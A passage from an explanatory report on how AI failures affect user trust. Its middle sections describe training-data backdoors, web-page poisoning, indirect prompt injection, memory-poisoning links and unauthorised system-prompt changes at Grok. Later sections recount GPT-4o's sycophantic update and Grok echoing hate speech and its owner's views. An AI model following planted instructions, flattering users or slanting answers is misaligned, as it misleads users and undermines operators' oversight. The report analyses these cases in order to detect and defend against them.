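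Use has meanwhile grown well beyond programmers. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and 1.2 billion by the end of September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). On passing a billion, OpenAI said that people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it. User totals can't confirm this, though it may be true of many users. A company that gains 350 million users and loses 50 million who no longer believe its answers will report growth of 300 million. A national opinion poll wouldn't show whether people trust a particular product either, because someone can worry about where AI is heading and still trust that product to plan a holiday.

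One reason distrust and use can grow together is that a distrusted tool may still save time. Suppose a developer needs 40 minutes to write a piece of code by hand. With an assistant, the developer spends 5 minutes describing the task and 10 minutes checking the result, and writes the code by hand after all if the result is wrong. If the assistant is wrong 30% of the time, the average cost is

5 + 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 27 minutes

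The developer saves 13 minutes per task on average, and would still save time if the assistant were wrong 60% of the time. So a person can truthfully say in a survey that they distrust the tool's accuracy and still use it every day. The calculation assumes that checking catches every error. It also depends heavily on how long checking takes. If checking took 30 minutes instead of 10, the average task would take 47 minutes, longer than without the assistant. Subtle errors are therefore especially harmful because they take longer to find, and ADTmag reports that developers' main complaint was output that is "almost right".

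In 2026, many developers appeared to limit their use in roughly this way. Those who develop with AI mostly use it to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). About 16% also visit Stack Overflow more often than before to check the source of an AI's answer. These figures are self-reported, and people who can run and test code can check an AI's answers more easily than someone asking about a pension.

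Other people keep using a product out of habit or because they have nothing better, like the student who turned to AI at 2 AM. At work, they may have no choice. Stack Overflow remarks that everybody is being asked to get on board with AI or be left behind. When an employer requires the tool, steady use is almost no evidence of trust, and a company that sells to businesses may not see any effect from an incident until contracts come up for renewal.

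### Estimating the effect of one incident

Trust and use both change for reasons unrelated to any failure, such as summer holidays, rivals' new models, and price increases. To estimate the effect of one incident, analysts often use difference-in-differences, which compares the affected product with a similar one that had no incident.

The figures below are assumed. Weekly retention is the share of one week's users who come back the next week.

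| Weekly retention | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected product | 80% | 76% | −4 points |
| Similar, unaffected product | 79% | 78% | −1 point |
| Estimated effect of the incident | | | −3 points |

Retention in the unaffected product fell 1 point over the same period, so analysts attribute 1 point of the affected product's 4-point drop to general causes and the other 3 to the incident. This assumes that retention in both products would have changed by the same amount without the incident. Analysts can't verify that directly, but they can check whether retention in the two products moved together in the months beforehand and whether anything else happened to only one of them, such as a price rise in the same week.

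The comparison also assumes that the incident did not affect the other product, which is doubtful if the two compete. If some unhappy users switched to the rival and used it more regularly, the rival's retention might otherwise have fallen from 79% to 77%. The general decline would then be 2 points, and the incident would have lowered the affected product's retention by only 2 points. If news of the failure instead discouraged people from using AI products generally, and the rival's retention would otherwise have stayed at 79%, the incident lowered the affected product's retention by 4 points. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from an economic consultancy, describes the same difficulty with share prices. If bad news about the chipmaker Intel lifts the shares of its rival AMD, an index that includes AMD is a poor guide to what Intel's shares would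 have done without the news.

Chance also affects the 3-point estimate. With 10,000 users in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, treating the groups as separate samples. With 1,000 users in each, it is about 5 points, so the apparent effect could easily be noise. A small company may therefore be unable to detect a loss of this size.

A company can sometimes find a better comparison among its own users. If a fault reached only users whose requests went to certain servers, and users were assigned to servers more or less at random, the remaining users make a good comparison group because they had the same app, prices and competing products. But this comparison captures only the effect of receiving bad answers. If the failure made the news, both groups heard about it, and the comparison misses any trust lost that way. Either comparison also measures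 only the effect on use, so the company still needs surveys or override rates to tell whether the people who stayed trust the product less.

### Whether distrust spreads to other products

Experiments suggest that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies about AI in government, with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care were cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technology workers showed a similar gap in a related study, so the gap isn't simply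 a result of knowing little about computers.

Longoni and colleagues favour the explanation that people see algorithms as much more alike than humans are. When they told participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the expected likelihood of error for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, not significantly different from the figure for a person. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. The inference could affect people's intentions, and perhaps their behaviour. Parents who read about an algorithm's mistakes in another state were about one point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm.

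These studies compare an algorithm's failure with a human's failure, not with no failure, so they don't measure how far a scandal at one company lowers trust in another company's AI. Some participants may have expected algorithms to do badly before they read anything. The drop from 5.28 to 4.64 is better evidence that the failure itself affected how people judged other algorithms, because everyone in that comparison read about the same failure by an algorithm and only the description of the other algorithms varied.

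Longoni and colleagues expect the effect to extend to customer service chatbots, but leave testing this to future research. One of their additional studies suggests the effect may depend on whom people blame. After a mistake in calculating benefits, participants rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm and 4.21 for another brand. A headline about "an AI" that invented a refund rule might therefore reduce trust in other chatbots more than a headline about the shop that ran it.

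Some of this spread of distrust would be reasonable. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies build or buy their systems separately, so the systems are unlikely to be alike. Commercial assistants are often more alike because many companies build on the same few models. If the clothing shop's assistant learned in training to invent deadlines, a customer has good reason to doubt another shop's assistant built on the same model. The customer has hardly any reason to doubt it if the first shop's assistant was wrong because an engineer set its search to use last year's folder.

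### Share prices after an incident

Researchers who can't see a company's usage records may use its share price instead, because share prices are public. In an event study, they estimate how the shares would normally have moved around the date of an incident, given the rest of the market, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the incident's effect. The fall in the shares of Google's parent after Bard's mistake includes the effect of whatever else moved them that day, so it is not an event-study estimate.

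*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied the method to 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, especially for small firms and in more recent events. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), a study of five US firms, reports an average loss of 21% after AI incidents and a loss of 0.13% across the industry over three days. With only five firms, the average is a poor guide to what a typical bank should expect, since four losses of 5% and one of 85% would also average 21%. The industry loss is consistent with distrust spreading to other firms, but bank shares often move by more than 0.13% on an ordinary day.

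Share prices are weak evidence about users' trust. Investors react to expected lawsuits, fines and repair costs as well as to departing customers, and they react only to what surprises them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices fell less after an incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. A small fall may therefore mean that investors expected the failure, even if users did not. Share prices also leave out most recorded failures. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, only 1,901 involved a company with securities filings from both before and after the event.

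## How planted or altered text corrupts a system's outputs

A company may learn from surveys and usage records that users trust its product less, but not why the product gave bad answers. One possible cause is that someone planted or altered text in the model's training data or in the text that the app assembles for each request. A stranger with a website or an employee with access to the system prompt may be able to do this without breaking into a server.

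*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) surveys attacks on AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code, and classifies them partly by where the planted material persists. For example, an instruction in a prompt usually lasts for one session, while a false entry in memory can last for months. The table lists five common routes.

| What someone changes | Layer affected | How long the effect lasts | What the user sees | Main defence |
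|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trained model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Normal answers, unless a trigger phrase appears | Filter the data and test for hidden triggers |
| Web pages that chatbots find | Retrieval | While the page stays in search results | A fluent answer, often with a link | Vet sources and warn when few are credible |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Text assembled for the request | Usually one session, but actions can be permanent | An odd answer or an action nobody requested | Separate content from instructions and limit tools |
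| Saved memories | Memory | Until someone deletes them | Slanted answers in one person's chats | Ask before saving and let users delete entries |
| System prompt | Operator's instructions | Until the company reverses the change | The same strange behaviour in many conversations | Require a second person to approve changes |

### Planted training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

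Earlier research assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker may need far fewer. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and repeated each combination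 three times, which made 72 models.

The planted documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the planted documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, and these effects may roughly cancel out.

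Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one experiment, they continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The pattern held even when they increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

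These results do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent steal data only in certain circumstances might need more examples. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training set, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many current models have. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

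If a customer accidentally triggers a backdoor, they may report an output that the company's staff can't reproduce. A company that rents its model can't remove the backdoor itself, though it can switch to a different model.

### Web pages that chatbots find

Planting a web page is easier than planting text in training data, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that the method works on the live web "without touching the model at all". The chatbot only has to find the page in a search and use it in an answer.

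In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether AI systems would recognise it as fake. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers released before peer review. The preprints acknowledged colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. Yet by April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "relatively rare", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not name the condition.

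Because the invented condition was new, no reliable page contradicted it. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which credible sources have published little. Data voids are also central to a dispute about Russian propaganda.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believed the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that NewsGuard tested chatbots with innocent, leading and malign questions and collected 450 answers, 56 of which linked to false Pravda stories. Overall, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

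*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower rate. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support the claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

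They conclude that data voids, not deliberate manipulation, caused the citations, because nearly all of them appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. If manipulation had worked, they argue, the citations would have appeared across all types of question. But a propagandist's pages should work best where no other pages cover the topic, as the posts about bixonimania did, so the pattern fits both explanations. The audit is better evidence that people who ask about well-covered topics will rarely encounter this material than it is of the cause.

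In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a larger audit of models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Demos asked them in English, German and French about 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under US and EU sanctions. Miller, who co-wrote the study, puts the total at 3,000 responses. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of the responses rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

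OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model, available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also said the study had tested its raw model rather than its finished product. A finished product may have better search or stricter filters, so the 16.6% isn't a reliable estimate for consumer chatbots. It also can't show a trend since 2025, because the audits used different questions, models and definitions of a bad answer. All of them chose questions likely to produce bad answers, so none of their figures is the error rate an ordinary user would see.

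Companies now sell the same technique as generative engine optimisation, which means designing web content so that chatbots find and repeat it. Miller counts more than 50 such companies and puts the market at about $1 billion in 2025. Much of this work may be harmless, like a shop rewriting its returns page so that chatbots quote the right deadline. A shop that leaves others to describe its returns policy has less control over what chatbots find. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, 42% of US adults now use chatbots to search for information.

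### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted page may contain commands as well as false claims. The model receives both the page and the operator's instructions as text, so it may follow commands in either. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text for the chatbot to read instead of talking to it directly.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collects examples of instructions to AI systems planted in real web pages. They include requests to review an Excel tutorial positively and to stream a song billions of times. Several look like jokes or protests against data collection. The examples show that people are trying this method, but they don't show that any chatbot followed the instructions.

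The potential harm depends on what the system can do. Suppose a customer of the clothing shop submits a product review containing hidden instructions to approve a refund. If the assistant can only look up orders, it will at worst give a strange answer, but if it can send money, the shop may lose money before anyone notices, and ending the session won't recover it.

Developers can label outside text as material to read rather than instructions to follow, and filter out suspicious passages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun judge that these measures help but are not yet reliable, and advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Limits outside the model are therefore especially important. For example, the shop could require staff to approve every refund.

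### Text saved in an assistant's memory

Planted text lasts longer if an assistant saves it to memory. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that a system supplies memories to the model as trusted context, so a false one can influence every request that recalls it. The paper also describes attacks in which one agent persuades others to save the attacker's goal in their memories.

Some businesses have tried to use AI assistants' memory for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request. The request asks the assistant to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor may get a biased product recommendation long after forgetting the button.

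Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different requests of this kind in links from email traffic. The requests came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free tools made the buttons easy to add to a website.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, so these figures don't measure how many people received a biased recommendation. It says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in Copilot. Microsoft also sells security tools for finding such links, so it has some commercial interest in the problem.

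*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark released in November, shows that planted memories can work in laboratory tests. It follows agents through many sessions before and after they encounter one piece of poisoned text, and found that a single encounter could change their behaviour in later sessions. Memory systems differed substantially in how often they retrieved the text, how far it spread and how much it affected behaviour, so a company's choice of memory design can affect how vulnerable its agents are.

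*Hidden in Memory* (2026) says assistants should save something to memory only when the user's own typed request asks for it. This rule is meant to stop instructions inside uploaded documents, but it may not stop the summary buttons, because they put the instruction in the box where the user normally types. To block those, an assistant could treat text that arrives through a link as untrusted, or show the user the proposed memory and ask for confirmation.

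Users can check the list of saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the false memory may slant the explanation too. Company staff may have trouble seeing the problem, because they will get a normal answer if they ask the same question from a fresh account.

### Grok and the unauthorised prompt change of May 2025

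An edit to the system prompt doesn't have to get past defences against outside text, because the model is supposed to follow the operator's instructions. The company's own staff are best placed to make such an edit.

On May 14, 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok about baseball, animals and taxes and got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. There is no evidence of organised killings of white farmers there. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes one user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got a reply that did not mention baseball. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* reported that the replies continued all afternoon.

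The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), said someone had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI restored the earlier prompt. It also promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports. In February, xAI had similarly blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

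This failure was unusually easy to spot because it appeared in answers to unrelated questions. If the new instruction had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have taken them for the model's normal answers on the subject, and the change could have lasted much longer.

### Grok and the old instructions of July 2025

Two months later, Grok failed again. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed the public prompt to instruct Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it updated separate code that supplied instructions to Grok on X. The update brought back old instructions the company had meant to retire.

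On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts followed provocation, including a troll account's post about children who had died in a flood in Texas, but others were unprovoked. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok stopped giving public text answers that afternoon and produced only images for a while, until those stopped too. The faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

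The public got several explanations. Early that evening, a post from Grok called the earlier replies an error "from an earlier model iteration". On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In its full statement late on Friday, July 11, xAI blamed the code update instead. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the statement.

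xAI said that its experiments had traced the behaviour to three lines in the old instructions. They directed Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement and agreement with earlier posts ahead of its "core values", so it amplified any hate speech already in a thread. The failure therefore needed text from two places, old instructions from the company and extremist posts from strangers. xAI apologised, removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

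The best-known precedent is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day. Tay and xAI's bot were both meant to be engaging, and both repeated the worst of what people showed them. But Tay's users set out to corrupt it, while xAI put much of the blame for the July posts on its own instructions.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

Before xAI had given its full account, Engadget interviewed Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* Messing said that neither manipulation by users nor the "politically incorrect" line in the public prompt seemed enough to explain the posts. A company that relied on one prompt line to prevent Nazi rhetoric, Messing said, would be "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause.

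Messing was discussing a different line from the three that xAI later identified, so this isn't a direct rebuttal. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how these systems respond. But Messing's broader point still applies, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread is fairly mild and should not produce praise for Hitler if training has discouraged such content or a filter checks posts before they appear. The update may well have triggered the failure without being its only cause.

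The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* argues, under the heading "A flimsy excuse", that the problem stemmed from Musk's efforts to build his own views into Grok. The article notes that the revised prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims as long as empirical evidence supported them.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because xAI published its prompts but little about its training data or methods. The timing supports xAI's account, since the worst posts came within hours of the update. If that account is correct, publishing the prompts was less useful than it seemed in May, because the harmful instructions came in through other code and people who read the public prompt in July focused on the wrong line.

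### Whether manipulation costs more trust than an honest mistake

An honest mistake suggests that a product is unreliable, but a manipulated answer may also suggest that the product serves someone else's interests, which gives users a reason to doubt even answers that look correct. In the earlier example of a shop suspected of rigging its assistant, one error in the shop's favor raised a customer's suspicion from 5% to 46%.

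Errors caused by manipulation also tend to occur where someone stands to gain. Suppose an assistant gets 5 answers out of 100 wrong. If the errors are random, an answer about which laptop to buy has a 5% chance of being wrong. But if only five of the user's questions are about shopping, and text planted by a seller caused all five errors there, every shopping answer is wrong. The assistant is 95% accurate in both cases, but a user who learns of the planted text has good reason to stop using it for shopping and keep using it for everything else.

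How much trust the company should lose depends on who changed the text. If a stranger planted a web page, the company may have been careless, but it did not set out to mislead anyone. An edit by the company's own staff raises more suspicion about its motives. Engadget reports that many people suspected Musk of making the May change himself because it happened at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, though the hour alone is very weak evidence.

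The evidence was firmer for Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the July shutdown. The Decoder reports that its visible reasoning showed it searching for Musk's own posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion. xAI acknowledged that the model had aligned itself with what Musk "might have said on a topic", according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, and changed the prompt to ask for independent analysis. Users who wanted neutral answers had good reason to trust Grok less on those subjects, whether or not xAI had intended the behaviour.

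After xAI fixed the July failure, however, some people on X complained that the company had lobotomised Grok and called for the return of "MechaHitler". They may have seen the repair itself as manipulation.

These episodes show why people might react more strongly to manipulation, but they don't measure how much it reduces trust. Like any other failure, manipulation doesn't reduce trust until users learn of it, and Microsoft argues that they may never notice a hidden memory. Even users who spot a wrong answer may not know what caused it. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments, for example, thought an honest error and a deliberate attempt to mislead were about equally likely. A wrong answer may therefore reduce trust by about the same amount whatever its cause, and any further loss would come when users learn that someone planted it.

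An experiment could test whether the explanation for an error affects users' trust by giving two groups the same wrong answer, then telling one group that an engineer had changed a setting and the other that a seller had planted a page. Researchers would need to ask about trust in both the company and the assistant, then observe whether people followed the assistant's advice when nobody had anything to sell.

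## Testing before release, and what tests miss

Planted text, badly chosen rewards and mistaken settings can all produce the same wrong answer, so a company has to test in several ways to catch problems before its users do. Developers usually start with cheap automatic tests and gradually move towards testing with real users, because a failure tends to do more harm the later they find it. A shop that rents its model can test in the same order when it changes its prompt, documents or filters.

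### The usual order of checks

Developers normally begin with offline evaluations, which test a model on a prepared set of prompts without live users. The shop might keep 500 questions about returns and deliveries, with the right answers, and rerun them after every change. This takes little work once someone has written the questions, and developers can quickly see when something has stopped working.

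Grading is harder when a question has no single right answer. Developers then often use another language model as the grader, and graders make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety testing document published with the model, reports that people who rechecked the work of OpenAI's factual-error grader agreed with it on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader caught more errors than the people did. Offline evaluations also can't find problems that nobody wrote a question about, and they can miss faults in live servers, as Anthropic's did with Claude in 2025.

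Next, people who know how the model should behave spend time talking to it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) calls these sessions "vibe checks". A tester may notice an irritating tone that no prepared question tests for. But expert time is expensive, and ten testers who spent a full working week on five-minute conversations would complete only about 4,800. Their impressions are also hard to weigh against a table of good scores.

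In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave. This is the main way to find out whether strangers can inject instructions or talk the model out of its refusals. Red teaming can be expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automatic searching for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU hour, that computing would cost about $1 million.

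Test results depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in an internal test of instructions hidden in outside content. On 1,810 attacks collected by the testing firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%. If every attempt had the success rate from the internal test, and attempts were independent, that chance would be only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search for failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how often users will encounter the failure.

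An A/B test gives the new version to randomly chosen real users while the others keep the old one. It can catch problems that depend on the live servers or on what people really ask, but it also exposes some users to a version that may be faulty. Small differences take a lot of data to detect. If users give a thumbs-down to 1% of the old version's answers and 1.1% of the new one's, the company would need about 160,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test also can't detect a problem that its chosen measures don't reflect.

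In a staged rollout, the company releases the new version to a small share of users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can reach, but it delays the full release and requires running two versions at once. It fails if the company widens the release before faults have had time to appear. If a product gives 10 million responses a day, a 1% stage produces 100,000. A fault that affects one response in 100,000 would then appear about once a day, and the person who received it might never report it.

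### Checks for tampering

Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, so companies also check where their data came from. Staff can record the source and date of every training file and retrieval document and anyone who changed it, along with a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if someone alters the file. With these provenance records, staff can detect later tampering, but not whether a web page was already poisoned when the company downloaded it.

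The trained model needs protection too. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. These measures should also make it harder to secretly alter the model.

A company can require a second person to approve each prompt change and then rerun its offline evaluations. Changes can still get around such a review. With Grok in 2025, someone bypassed it in May, and old instructions returned through separate code in July. A stronger check would capture the complete text the model receives on the live system, compare it with the approved version, and stop the release if any difference is unexplained. This would take little effort and would probably have alerted xAI's staff to the old instructions in July.

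### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed most of these checks but still failed. It combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI weighed this signal alongside several others when scoring the model's answers.

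The new signal seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen even if each change looks harmless when tested alone. Suppose, using assumed numbers, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user approval makes up 20% of the total score, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change adds another 20% for something that also rises with approval, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, and the model learns to flatter.

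OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined update generally looked good. But none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. That result was not fully independent evidence, because the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones.

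Some expert testers said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good numbers, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite the testers' impressions. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

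OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, and three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did so before the launch, as the article implies, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

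OpenAI described the version it restored in the rollback as more balanced, but the Times reports that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding, so the rollback removed only the worst of the flattery.

Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. This is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31% chance of being bad. Cancelling every such launch would discard many good updates, but a 31% chance is more than enough reason to spend a few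 days writing a test for whatever bothers the testers. Such a test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

### What changed in later releases

On May 2, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behaviour and personality problems, give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also said it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

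The tests OpenAI promised are the easiest change to see. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to produce answers the grader scores well. The A/B figures are somewhat better evidence because they come from real conversations, though a grader could miss the same kinds of sycophancy in both settings.

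In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations about mental health. By September 2026, its tests in these areas included long simulated conversations in which it graded every reply. The length matters because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failure, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Flattery that may seem harmless in a single reply would not seem so after a hundred in a row.

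Announcements have improved less consistently. The April 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes only "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded. In June 2025, OpenAI warned of odd noises in a voice update, including sounds resembling ads. Two months later, it announced a "warmer" GPT-5 and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests, according to a notice quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. In January 2026, it announced a change to a system prompt.

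OpenAI's notes on style updates in February and March 2026 list no limitations. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking in some modes and accidentally shortened it in the Extended mode as well. It restored the setting on February 4. The notes have no separate entry for January 10, so a user who noticed worse answers that month would have found no explanation there.

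The other promises are harder to check. OpenAI now requires models of GPT-6 Astra's class to pass alignment tests before wider use by its own staff, but those tests mainly cover agents that overstep their instructions. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gives testers' misgivings about tone more weight than before, because it might hold back a launch over them without the public knowing. The release notes up to August 2026 mention no opt-in alpha phase. Commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The sycophantic update had done well on measures that included users' daily return.

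### The arithmetic of rare failures

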